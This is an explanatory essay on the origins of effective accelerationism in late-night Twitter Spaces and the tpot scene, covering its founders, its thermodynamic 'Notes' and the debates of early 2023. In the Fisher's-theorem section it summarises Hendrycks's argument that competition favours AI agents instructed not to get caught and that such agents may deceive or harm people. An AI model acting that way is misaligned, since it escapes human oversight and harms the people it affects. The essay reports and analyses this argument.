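# How effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew out of Twitter Spaces and the "tpot" subculture

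## Pseudonymous Twitter, tpot and late-night audio rooms before May 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a pro-technology movement whose supporters want AI to develop faster and oppose most limits on it. Two pseudonymous users, Bayeslord and Beff Jezos, hosted months of late-night conversations in live audio rooms on Twitter (now X) before the movement took its name in May 2022. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist and machine-learning engineer whom Forbes identified in December 2023. Bayeslord speaks and writes under the pseudonym.

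### Effective altruism and LessWrong

The "effective" in "effective accelerationism" is a joke about effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. EA developed alongside a community of bloggers and readers who called themselves rationalists. The economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started the rationalists' first blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. By 2009 Yudkowsky had moved to his own site, LessWrong, where commenters tried to correct their biases and argued at length about science, philosophy and the danger that a hostile AI would wipe out humanity.

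In The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* (2023), Tara Isabella Burton describes EA as one of rationalism's sister movements. Its typical recruit took a well-paid job in technology or finance and gave the money to global health, though part of the movement also took up Yudkowsky's worry about AI. Both communities had ties to Silicon Valley. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's research institute, and Burton writes that rationalist habits and jokes became intertwined with the culture of startup founders generally.

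### This part of Twitter

During the 2010s some rationalists and effective altruists grew tired of all this. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Burton that his time there had been like a vitamin deficiency. He said he had put aside friendship and creativity as luxuries, and only a long illness made him reconsider. People with similar stories turned to meditation, ritual, Tarot and poetry, and talked about it on Twitter. They called themselves "postrationalists", or "postrats", and many also used the name tpot, for "this part of Twitter".

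Venkatesh Rao, who ran the blog Ribbonfarm and was an active Twitter user for fifteen years, recalls that by 2015 Twitter held thousands of small subcultures without clear edges. He says his co-blogger, Sarah Perry, started the one that people came to call postrat Twitter, and that tpot emerged around 2018 as "partly a descendant" of it. Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot* dates the scene's growth later, to roughly the time of the coronavirus pandemic. Both dates could be right if the scene started small and grew once people were stuck indoors. mattiasinspace, writing about the scene's in-person gathering Vibecamp, recalls that in 2021 the group still went by either "ingroup" or "TPOT".

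Tpot's customs are easier to describe than its membership. Many of the best-known accounts were pseudonymous; one, eigenrobot, had 43,000 followers when Burton wrote. The same account might post an in-joke, then an earnest thought about spiritual life, then something that could be either. Users were also expected to be friendly. *tpot lore & canon* (christineist, 2024), a compilation of the scene's memes and favourite posts, lists "practice good reply game" second and "Liking a tweet before replying" a few lines later.

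*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous and hostile essay, calls the postrats a "loose association of cliques" that deliberately hid its ideas behind irony. The essay explains this through the notion of legibility. States prefer things they can measure and tax, so anyone who distrusts power has a reason to be hard to read. In this account, disappointed rationalists who have watched opponents twist every plain proposal stop making them and become "quieter and more ironic", until outsiders cannot tell the jokes from the beliefs. This is a critic's reconstruction, and plenty of tpot posters were surely just having fun, but it does explain why a community open to anyone still baffled newcomers.

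It also helps to explain why people disagree about who belonged. Burton treats "postrationalist" and "TPOT" as two names for one group, whereas Rao says TPOT descended only partly from the postrationalists. Know Your Meme lists Rao among tpot's prominent people, but he says that he never saw himself as part of it, despite having many friends there, because he was a generation older and "politically a world away". He also says that others wrote Ribbonfarm into the scene's founding story after the fact. Tpot had no membership list, so a claim that some person or movement "came from tpot" can rest only on who talked to whom and on shared habits.

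### How far e/acc belongs to tpot

For e/acc the evidence is indirect. When Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 he called it a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", a phrase that the writer Nadia Asparouhova quotes in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). He seems to have meant the feverish, half-joking posters of technology Twitter at large, a bigger and vaguer crowd than tpot. Neither Rao's history nor the Know Your Meme entry mentions Bayeslord, Jezos or e/acc. The omission from christineist's list is more telling, since that list dates from October 2024, when e/acc was already well known, and it has room for EA, existential risk, the philosopher Nick Land and the pseudonymous AI poster Roon. (Its compiler does warn that it does not represent the whole scene.)

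The founders did share a vocabulary with tpot. It included "shape rotators vs wordcels", a joke that divides people who think in mathematics and space from people who think in words. In a February 2024 Space, Jezos complained that AI-safety "wordcels" should not hold all the power in the future. Another shared term was "illegibility", and Bayeslord used the idea in March 2023 to explain why e/acc had spread. The founders had put out bare principles and left sympathisers to recognise them, which made the movement hard to read and "helped minimize the attack surface area", according to notes a listener typed during the conversation (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*). This is very close to the tactic that the anonymous critic had attributed to the postrats fifteen months earlier, but Bayeslord said the founders had hit on it by accident because they were too busy to write more.

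Jezos's account of himself also resembles a postrat's. In the same conversation he said that mathematicians and physicists can fall into "a doomer rabbit hole of rationality" and come out nihilists, and that he got out by studying the forces that produced life and intelligence. ("Doomer" is the e/acc word, usually hostile, for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity.) But he found consolation in physics and economic growth rather than in ritual and friendship, as Burton's subjects did. E/acc also did not keep tpot's etiquette. The musician Grimes, who was broadly sympathetic, asked the founders in March 2023 for "slightly less dunking", by which she meant less public ridicule of Yudkowsky.

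On balance, e/acc seems to have developed alongside tpot rather than within it. Its founders used the same platform, the same kind of pseudonym and some of the same jokes, but any of them could have done so without belonging to the scene, because by 2022 such jokes circulated well beyond it.

### The older accelerationists

The second half of the name comes from accelerationism, an older family of theories about speeding up capitalism and technology. By the late 2010s, its online followers had split into camps whose labels all ended in "/acc". Left accelerationists (l/acc) wanted to take over the technology capitalism had produced and use it to get beyond capitalism. Right accelerationists (r/acc), who drew on Nick Land, wanted capitalism to run free of democratic control. Unconditional accelerationists (u/acc) thought nobody could steer the process and declined to recommend a politics for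 it. The name e/acc replaced the first letter with the "e" of effective altruism, a small pun at the expense of both traditions, and Bayeslord later called it "a joke label".

Land matters most here, since the founders' phrase "techno-capital machine", for markets and technology seen as one self-improving system, closely follows his picture, though they dropped most of its menace. In the March 2023 conversation with Bayeslord and Jezos, Amjad Masad, the founder of the coding company Replit, summarised Land's view as being that capitalism is a way of producing artificial intelligence, that it will not collapse under its contradictions as Marx expected, and that it may not run for humanity's benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen, also speaking, said that most earlier accelerationists, left or right, had wanted to speed things up in order to break them. He wanted to speed things up because he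 thought growth was good, and Jezos agreed that this was e/acc.

### How a Space works

Twitter Spaces, live voice-only conversations inside the app, gave this mixture a place to form. When a user opens or speaks in a Space, a purple bubble appears at the top of their followers' timelines until the room closes, as Twitter's *Spaces is here, let's chat* (2021) explains. Anyone who taps it enters as a listener and can react with emojis, follow captions or ask to speak. The host chooses the speakers and can mute them, take away the microphone or remove them from the room. Chapman (2021), in *Twitter Spaces*, a guide for university staff, reports that at the time ten people could speak at once and any number could listen. By the autumn of 2021 a host could also have two co-hosts, according to 9to5Mac's *Twitter now lets anyone host a Space on iOS and Android devices*.

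With ten microphones available, everyone in a room of five or ten people could talk. In the small hours, the purple bubble for a live Space reached only people who followed one of the speakers and happened to be awake and scrolling, so it was more likely to bring in people with the same preoccupations than critics.

### Five to twenty people at three in the morning

Bayeslord told Andreessen that the early rooms had 5 or 10 people, "maybe 20", at 3 or 4 a.m., and that "we were just riffing". Jezos gave a similar account in February 2024, according to the machine-made transcript in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). He likened the 3 a.m. Spaces to a campfire where hunters compare notes at the end of the day, except that these were "hunter-gatherers of code". They discussed the meaning of life and the direction of civilisation. Jezos recalled that the regulars began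 by mocking effective altruists, AI safety researchers and "hall monitors" of every kind, and "bonded over that".

He began joining Spaces because he was lonely and wanted to meet people in technology. His work at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, was so secret that he could hardly socialise with colleagues, and he found little else to do in Mountain View, where he lived. Jezos told Grimes that "we were all" machine-learning engineers at big technology companies when the e/acc Spaces began, according to diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), another set of typed notes. Asparouhova writes, more cautiously, that many in the group worked in Big Tech, were frustrated by their employers' timidity and tweeted to vent.

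Pseudonyms made the venting possible. An engineer who attacked AI safety under a real name was in effect making a statement about an employer, and Jezos said the group had created anonymous accounts so that no PR department could censor them. He registered his first account with a disposable email address. When Twitter later locked him out over posts saying that Covid had come from a laboratory, he could not get back in without a working address.

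Speech also suited these people because it was quick. Rationalists argued in essays, often very long ones, and expected outsiders who disagreed to read them first and reply with essays of their own. Bayeslord said that he and Jezos were busy and did not want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals". In a Space, one person could raise an unfinished idea and another could complete it. Jezos also thought tweets were too short for subtle arguments, so the group used the rooms for more serious discussion than it posted publicly.

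The same conditions made the talk easy to agree with. Bayeslord has said that the group was uncovering a "latent belief structure" that its members already held, and that many other people turned out to hold it too. The movement's later growth supports the second claim. But a few friends talking at 3 a.m. in a room whose host picks the speakers would probably have felt they were discovering a widely held belief even if they weren't.

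### When the talks began

Reports of the dates differ. Asparouhova writes that Jezos and a handful of other accounts started their late-night discussions on Spaces "in the early days of the Covid pandemic". In the 2024 transcript, Jezos said "I think this is like in 2021" and placed it in the second year of Covid. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the ideas came together "over a month or two". Bayeslord also recalled talking with Jezos "back last January" about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which is about inventions that could destroy civilisation and the surveillance that might prevent it.

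The phrase "last January", spoken in March 2023, could mean January 2022 or January 2023. But Bayeslord tied the conversation to a time when Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded EA causes, seemed to be gaining political power. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022 and police arrested him the next month, so the conversation must have taken place in January 2022. Bayeslord also told Grimes on 12 March 2023 that the group had been talking in Spaces "a year ago", which suggests around the same time.

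The earliest version cannot be right, because Spaces did not exist in the spring of 2020. Twitter opened them to selected hosts in December 2020, as Nieman Lab reports, and to every account with at least 600 followers on 3 May 2021. Anyone with the phone app could host one from 21 October 2021, whatever their following, according to Engadget's *Twitter rolls out Spaces hosting duties to everyone on Android and iOS* (2021). Jezos and his friends may well have been talking on Twitter in some other form during the first lockdowns.

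This check doesn't rule out Jezos's date of 2021, although until late October an obscure anonymous account would have had to use a room hosted by someone else. The date also fits with Bayeslord's "month or two" if Jezos meant when the late-night group formed and Bayeslord meant the shorter period in which its conversation turned into a set of principles. That period most likely fell between January 2022 and the spring, when one of the regulars began taking notes.

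## The name, the first posts and the memes, May to December 2022

The group's ideas appeared in writing on 31 May 2022, when a user who wrote as "swarthy" (@zestular on Twitter) published a Substack newsletter that defined effective accelerationism at length. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* lists this post and a few tweets from 31 May and 1 June as the earliest known references to the movement. In the tweets, @zestular, Jezos (then @BasedBeff) and a third account, @creatine_cycle, took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". In the newsletter, swarthy already defended the idea against the "misconceptions" that it was the same as effective altruism or right accelerationism. The regulars had probably heard both complaints in the Spaces.

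Jezos's own announcement invited readers to "join us in this new endeavour" and puzzled many of them. The New Atlantis reports that several users asked what the f*** e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja said that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the group "absolutely bonkers". Jezos has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post. On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a more serious text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in which they tried to derive the movement from physics.

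### Who named it and who wrote the first post

The name most likely came from @zestular, or "Zesty". Jezos said in March 2023 that the group had decided to troll effective altruists "a bit", and that he thought Zesty had come up with "e/acc". Zesty had gone quiet by then, and Bayeslord explained that he was in an "off-cycle" from Twitter, according to the notes on diyhpl.us.

The authorship of the first post is less clear. Know Your Meme credits @zestular, Jezos and @creatine_cycle, while other summaries add Bayeslord as a fourth author. Jezos said in February 2024 that the first post was on his original Substack, which he could no longer access, if the machine-made transcript on AlphaGrowth is right. But the July *Notes* refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy". Jezos co-wrote that line six weeks after the first post, so it is better evidence than his memory nearly two years later.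 He may have been thinking of a copy, or of something the group had drafted together.

Later accounts tend to leave out @zestular. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Fridman introduces Jezos as the movement's creator. Jezos says he wrote "the manifesto" with his co-founder Bayeslord, which is true if he means the *Notes*.

Bayeslord had also published posts on e/acc without a co-author by July 2022, since the *Notes* recommend "recent posts by Bayeslord". Those posts are hard to trace now. Reletter's listing of Bayeslord's Substack, *bayeslore*, counts five issues but displays only four, all later pieces on meditation, nativism, memetics and openness in AI. The *Notes* and the recorded conversations are therefore a better guide to what Bayeslord thought at the time.

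### The argument of the Notes

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* consists of some three dozen bullet points, which its authors call "quickly put together". They start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that life arose through "dissipative adaptation". When an outside source keeps driving energy through a jumble of molecules, some of them shift into new arrangements, absorbing energy and shedding it as heat. A shift that sheds a lot of heat is hard to undo, so over time the matter may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy. Jezos and Bayeslord extend this idea to the whole universe, which they say "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts more of it to entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or food, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become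 useless.

They then work upwards from molecules to markets:

- **Life.** A living thing turns more energy into heat than a rock of the same mass (Jezos's own example, on Fridman's podcast), and many living things turn over more than one. So life replicates, and evolution is a special case of the physics.
- **Intelligence.** Evolution adapts a species over generations. Intelligence does the same job faster, by finding patterns that help an organism to get resources. Consciousness appears when intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
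- **Markets.** Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. They compete, and a capitalist economy sends resources to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is "hence a form of intelligence", a view that a footnote traces to Nick Land.

The authors then move from description to advice, writing that e/acc aims to acknowledge this process and help accelerate it. They want to rely on markets rather than planners, arguing that variety makes a system adaptable. They say the movement should follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean the physical bias towards larger and cleverer civilisations.

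Since the physics applies to any kind of matter, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The text attributes the view that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", so the founders evidently did not expect every supporter to share it. One sentence addresses the fear that unconscious machines might replace people, claiming that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones.

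### Whether the physics holds up

The *Notes* derive dissipative adaptation from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results. The Jarzynski equality lets physicists calculate the free-energy difference between two states by repeatedly measuring the work done in driving a system from one to the other, however quickly they drive it. The Crooks fluctuation theorem compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. The older fluctuation-dissipation theorem relates the random jitter of a system near equilibrium to its response to a small push.

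The three are closely related, and the Jarzynski equality can be derived from the Crooks theorem in a few lines. Jezos trained as a theoretical physicist, so the hybrid name seems to come from haste more than ignorance. He does not seem to have defended the name, and he left it out when he repeated the underlying claim on Fridman's podcast.

That claim has a more serious problem than its label. In a simplified form, the Crooks theorem is

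P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy that the forward process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. A breaking egg produces a great deal of entropy, so the right-hand side is enormous and nobody ever sees an egg reassemble itself. This is where the word "exponentially" comes from. But the equation compares a process only with its own reversal. It does not rank two different futures, such as a galaxy full of computers and a single planet full of forests, because their chances also depend on where matter starts and how easily it can get to each.

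Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens, and a movement that wants acceleration needs a claim about speed. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly to observe. Kinetics, a different part of physics and chemistry, deals with the speed of change.

The move from physics to economics is even looser. The *Notes* first say that life converts free energy to entropy. Later, when discussing the will of the universe, they say that civilisation converts free energy "to utility", and in between they write "utility/energy" as if the two were one quantity. But utility means usefulness to somebody, and a forest fire turns a great deal of free energy into heat without necessarily being useful to anyone. The *Notes* never explain why a universe that favoured using up free energy would also favour utility.

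Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the scientific language "seems designed to woo" technologists, who will trust it because it sounds scientific. It may well have had that effect, but Jezos describes a more innocent motive. He was founding a company that designs computers around thermodynamics, and he wrote the post as "a set of notes for myself" about seeing civilisation in thermodynamic terms too.

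### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were correct, it would not show that anyone should help along the process it describes. Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the general point that how things are does not by itself establish how they ought to be. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the *Notes* by imagining a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but explains that her death is the "will of the universe", since the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. He spends the rest of the appointment on nitrogen mineralization. Even if his chemistry is right, he has given no reason to let her die.

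It is also odd to campaign for something that physics makes overwhelmingly likely. Mother Jones says e/acc's supporters believe that faster profit-driven innovation is both morally good and inevitable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading?* draws a similar conclusion from the e/acc worldview, that "we may not have much choice in the matter".

Jezos answers this second difficulty by saying, as he told Fridman, that the future will be better "statistically" and that pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that a belief in decline helps to bring it about. Optimism would work the same way, so a movement could shift the odds. This is a reasonable claim about startups and investment, where confidence does affect results, but in making it he concedes that people could also choose otherwise.

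He replied only briefly to the doctor's case. On the podcast he described the thermodynamic process and then added that it "is good and we should keep it going". With that premise, the argument no longer derives an "ought" from an "is", but the premise is a moral judgement that the physics does nothing to support.

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, argues that Jezos would not welcome an AI that killed everyone and left nothing conscious behind, because he thinks a world with more consciousness is worth more than a world with less. This is a recognisable ethical view, and a better foundation than entropy. But it depends heavily on the sentence about zombies, because growth is then good only if the winners are conscious. The *Notes* assert, without evidence, that they will be.

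### Posts, Spaces and a small audience

The *Notes* open by saying that they follow "several of our public and private conversations", and close by inviting readers to follow the authors on Twitter, "as we often host Twitter spaces discussing these ideas". The posts thus grew out of conversations and brought new people into them. Someone who had missed the 3 a.m. sessions could read the principles in ten minutes and argue about them in the next Space. The arrangement also made the doctrine hard to criticize, since its defenders could always reply that the text was only rough notes and that the real discussion was happening live.

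Few people were following e/acc in 2022. Know Your Meme cites four tweets from that year as examples of "moderate virality". On 19 June, @Andr3jH joked about a proposed e/acc flag and got just over 200 likes in ten months. @utsu__kun posted about the movement on 28 July. A tweet by @bryancsk on 16 October had about 170 likes after six months, and one by @growing_daniel the next day had about 200.

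The intervals imply that the likes were counted in April 2023, after Andreessen had joined the founders in a Space. An encyclopedia of memes chose these posts as the notable examples, so most e/acc posts presumably got fewer likes. Likes do not measure how many people read the *Notes*, which Jezos remembers as having gone "somewhat viral", but they suggest a following of hundreds or perhaps a few thousand.

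Jezos says Twitter locked him out of his account over his Covid posts shortly before Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022. He therefore had to start again within five months of using that account to announce the movement.

### Jokes and slogans

The parody in the name worked because anyone who knew effective altruism got the joke at once, and "e/acc" was short enough to fit after a username. Jezos later gave the name a serious meaning too, saying in March 2023 that "effective" referred to being effective in what you contribute to the techno-capital machine. This sounded rather like effective altruists' own advice to work out where your effort will do most and put it there.

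Much of the vocabulary that people now associate with e/acc is harder to place in 2022:

| Expression | Earliest dated example | Context |
|---|---|---|
| "e/acc" | 31 May 2022 | Tweets and the swarthy post |
| "will of the universe" | 10 July 2022 | The *Notes* |
| "decel" | March 2023 | Jezos, in the Space with Andreessen |
| "memetic optimism virus" | December 2023 | Fridman, quoting Jezos |
| "accelerate or die" | January 2024 | A newspaper headline |

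The true dates may be earlier, because tweets disappear and most of the conversation was never written down. "Decel", short for "decelerationist" and an insult for anyone who wants to slow or restrict technology, was surely in use before March 2023, since Jezos introduced it with "we call it". But the *Notes* use only the milder "deceleration" and "AGI alarmists", meaning people who fear artificial general intelligence. The language seems to have become harsher as the movement grew.

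"Accelerate or die" probably also circulated before any newspaper printed it. The New Atlantis quotes a longer version of the same threat from Jezos, "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". The short version has lasted, and Hsu uses it as a chapter title for an interview with Jezos in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, from May 2025, objects that the slogan presents a false choice and lets supporters dismiss anyone who asks questions as a "decel" or "doomer". The objection is fair, because it is possible to speed up some technologies and slow others, as most governments try to do.

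### Vague by accident or by design

Bayeslord and Jezos give different explanations for why e/acc was so hard to define. In the March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, Bayeslord said the founders were too busy to write more, whereas Jezos said that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) quotes Jezos as saying more generally that an ideology in the age of social media has to be engineered "to be viral".

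He told Fridman that the group wrapped its serious claims in jokes so that nobody could be sure whether it meant them, and that this "purposefully camouflaged" the movement while it was small. He said it is "very hard to argue with a cartoon frog" and still take yourself seriously. He called e/acc a "very thin cultural framework" from which people could make their own versions, and he wanted many of them so that the movement would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop".

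Both explanations may be partly true. The founders could have chosen the jokes deliberately and left the doctrine thin because they had jobs. Still, Jezos's version seems neater than the evidence from 2022 supports. The *Notes* contain no frog memes. They are dense and apparently quite earnest, and someone trying to write something viral would probably have left out the theorems. By December 2023 he was also explaining a success, which may have led him to overstate how much was planned.

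The vagueness helped the movement recruit. A supporter could like markets, nuclear power or open-source software, or simply be tired of colleagues' pessimism, without having to accept that machines should take humanity's place in space. But it also meant that few people could say what e/acc stood for. *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (The Irish Times, September 2023) found "many different explanations" of the phrase. White complains that supporters can use it to justify almost anything they want to do.

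The founders also had trouble explaining what e/acc stood for. When Fridman asked Jezos for the movement's goals, he replied that the "human techno-capital memetic machine" should become self-aware and "hyperstitiously engineer its own growth", and Fridman had to ask him to define each word. Bayeslord got tired of reading that e/acc opposed AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. "From now on I don't want to see a single tweet" saying so, Bayeslord wrote, because the founders considered that work valuable. But they had chosen to publish a few principles and let strangers fill in the rest, and some of those strangers had decided that e/acc was against alignment.

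## What was argued in the Spaces of early 2023

By early 2023 the founders had a larger and richer audience. On about 3 March Bayeslord hosted a Space with Jezos, Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad. A listener's typed notes, published on diyhpl.us, are the best surviving record of what people argued in these Spaces. The notes are rough, with gaps, some speakers labelled "??" and guesses at names (the philosopher Deleuze appears as "Deleauves"), so quotations from them are close but not exact. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, quotes Jezos's line that e/acc began with Big Tech engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", and her wording matches the notes almost perfectly. That is good evidence of the typist's accuracy if she worked from the audio, but she may have used the notes.

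The conversation opened with the origin story. After Jezos accepted Andreessen's view as e/acc ("Nailed it"), Andreessen said the group was "in violent agreement" and suggested they find something to disagree about. He then complained about excessive caution, and the others agreed with that too.

Nobody on stage spoke for AI safety. When Masad asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had made something useful, Bayeslord offered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. The closest thing to a dispute came from a speaker identified only as "anton". He thought the technology industry had added little to humanity's power over nature in thirty years, and that people would believe in progress once technologists delivered some. Masad instead blamed the "decels", and thought ChatGPT had already raised the average IQ.

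### The cost of going slowly

Andreessen argued that the main problem since the 1970s has been too little change. He said that when an economy grows slowly, people fight over existing wealth, and everyone goes without what faster growth would have paid for. He blamed the precautionary principle, the presumption that new things are harmful until shown otherwise, because under it the people who stop things get the moral credit. He concluded that "we need to slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". Anton added that most people who ever lived had endured conditions like those of a nuclear winter, and that technology had rescued their descendants.

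Much of this is convincing when applied to housing or nuclear power. But it doesn't distinguish a technology that might do some harm from one that might cause human extinction. Extinction would eliminate all the years that would have followed, not just the benefits lost during a delay. If civilisation can expect another thousand good years, waiting one year gives up about a thousandth of them. The wait is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

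A year-long pause might do nothing for safety, and people who die during that year would get no share of the later benefits. The two sides would have to argue about the size of these effects, but nobody in the room tried to estimate them.

### Bostrom's panopticon

Bayeslord worried about a surveillance state, saying "I just don't want to live in a panopticon." "Super paraphrasing" Nick Bostrom, Bayeslord said Bostrom had recommended a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government to keep civilisation stable. Bayeslord said the idea had seemed more realistic after Covid.

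Bostrom does describe such a system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and nothing could deter them, civilisation could not last. Only a state able to catch such people beforehand could cope, so he sketches one where every citizen wears a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones. Software monitors the feed and alerts "freedom officers" to anything suspicious.

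"Recommendation" was too strong a word for Bostrom's argument. He calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. But Bayeslord's reading had a basis in the paper, which describes the protection that surveillance and global governance would give as "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions". In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023), who are academic critics rather than accelerationists, think that such reasoning may lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique, settled on a fairer description after a reader objected: Bostrom argues for the panopticon "pro-tanto", as one reason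 to be weighed against others.

None of this answers Bostrom's question. A bomb made of glass and batteries would be just as dangerous if people rejected the panopticon, and nobody in the Space said what they would do about one.

### Whether anyone can plan

More generally, the speakers objected that planners cannot predict complicated systems. Bayeslord said written rules might work for tomorrow or perhaps next week, but called steering civilisation over thousands or millions of years "laughable". Jezos said that a central controller needs to see everything, while a market has many local controllers, each of them a company that has spotted a problem and hopes to profit by fixing it. Andreessen saw "the communist impulse" in any plan by intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford to choose humanity's path.

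Jezos used Covid as his example. He said China bet on one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and found the best trade-off sooner. But he described the trade-off as "appeasing worried people" against economic growth, which leaves out the more than one million Americans who died.

Scott Alexander answered a similar argument, by the economist Tyler Cowen, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how AI will turn out, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, Alexander writes, nobody would know what to expect, but it would be odd to conclude that it was harmless.

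Bayeslord made a slightly different claim, that attempts to control AI would themselves go wrong. This is a reasonable worry about any particular rule, but someone who cannot foresee the effects of regulation cannot foresee the effects of leaving AI alone either. Few regulators hope to steer civilisation for a million years, and a licence for training a large model is a rule about next year.

### Jezos and Fisher's theorem

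Jezos also gave a mathematical reason for preferring many experiments to one plan. He said that theorems by Ronald Fisher, the statistician and evolutionary biologist, show that "if you want to go fast you have to embrace variance". He claimed that "decels" want to remove variance because a uniform system is easier to control. He admitted that more variance brings "more potential for downside, sure", but thought the upside was worth it.

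He probably had in mind Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fisher found that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members differ. In a simple version with separate generations, each type's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, and its share of the population grows or shrinks accordingly. Then:

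new mean = old mean + variance / old mean

Take two populations, each with three equally common types and an average fitness of 1:

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of the three types | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Variance | 0.0067 | 0.1667 |
| Shares after one round | 30%, 33.3%, 36.7% | 16.7%, 33.3%, 50% |
| Mean fitness after one round | about 1.007 | about 1.167 |

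Jezos is partly right, because spreading the types five times as widely makes the gain twenty-five times as large, and a regulator who made every type identical would eliminate the gain.

But selection uses up the variance it depends on. After enough rounds, almost everyone in the second population belongs to the 1.5 type. Progress then stops until new variants appear, and the theorem doesn't help find good ones.

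Fitness here also means only success at leaving copies. A commenter on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a LessWrong post about a later debate, remarks that the usual word for an entity bent on growth is "cancer", and that it tends to kill its host. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the full case in the same month as the Space. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from premises much like Jezos's and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI systems vary, and companies copy the ones that do well. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will tend to win and other companies will imitate it.

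This can happen even if the AI isn't malicious. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, counts a system that puts many people out of work as "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, even if it has no idea what a human is. Jezos could reply that customers do the selecting and don't buy tools that hurt them. This is a good answer for faults that customers notice, but a weaker one for deception or harm to others.

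The formula's most serious omission is a variant that destroys the whole population. In the formula, a bad type only loses its own share. Suppose every round carries a 2 percent chance of producing something that kills all the types at once. Average fitness still climbs in each population that survives, but after fifty rounds about 64 percent of populations are gone. The 2 percent is invented, but any fixed risk would eventually destroy nearly every population if the rounds continued, and a historian in a surviving one would see only the climb. Variance works well in markets because a bankrupt company mostly ruins its own investors. The two sides disagree about whether a failed AI experiment would be as well contained.

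Grimes came close to this objection in her own Space with the founders on 12 March. When Jezos said that the same force had assembled life and markets, she replied that there had been six extinctions and "Life was not well assembled." Bayeslord began to answer that any fluctuation away from the average growth was, but the typed sentence breaks off there. If Bayeslord meant that extinctions are temporary declines in long-term growth, that is true only for the lineages that survived.

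### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's language model LLaMA gave the argument about variance a practical example. Meta had released the model to approved researchers, and someone had put its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Masad said this had happened "today", which helps date the conversation. He was delighted, and thought nobody could lock such models down when anyone could copy a file. Jezos predicted that millions of users trying out different models would beat "200 researchers in SF".

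Andreessen asked what the leak would change in the next twelve months, and Bayeslord answered with an idea called "alpha dissipation". Alpha is investors' slang for a return above the market's. Bayeslord argued that if companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of civilisation stays weak, so a criminal who builds a comparable system gains a large advantage over everyone else. If the models spread, banks, hospitals and ordinary people adapt to them, and the advantage shrinks. Bayeslord thought no central body could organise all that adaptation, and saw the leak of the LLaMA weights as a step towards it, but was unsure how large a step.

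This argument is strong for software, because a bank with the same tools as the thieves can look for its own weak points first. But it depends on defenders acting quickly. Publishing a model that helps people make a virus does not make anyone immune, and nobody can recall the file while a vaccine is being developed. For such dangers, Bostrom suggests nearly the opposite, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order rather than letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

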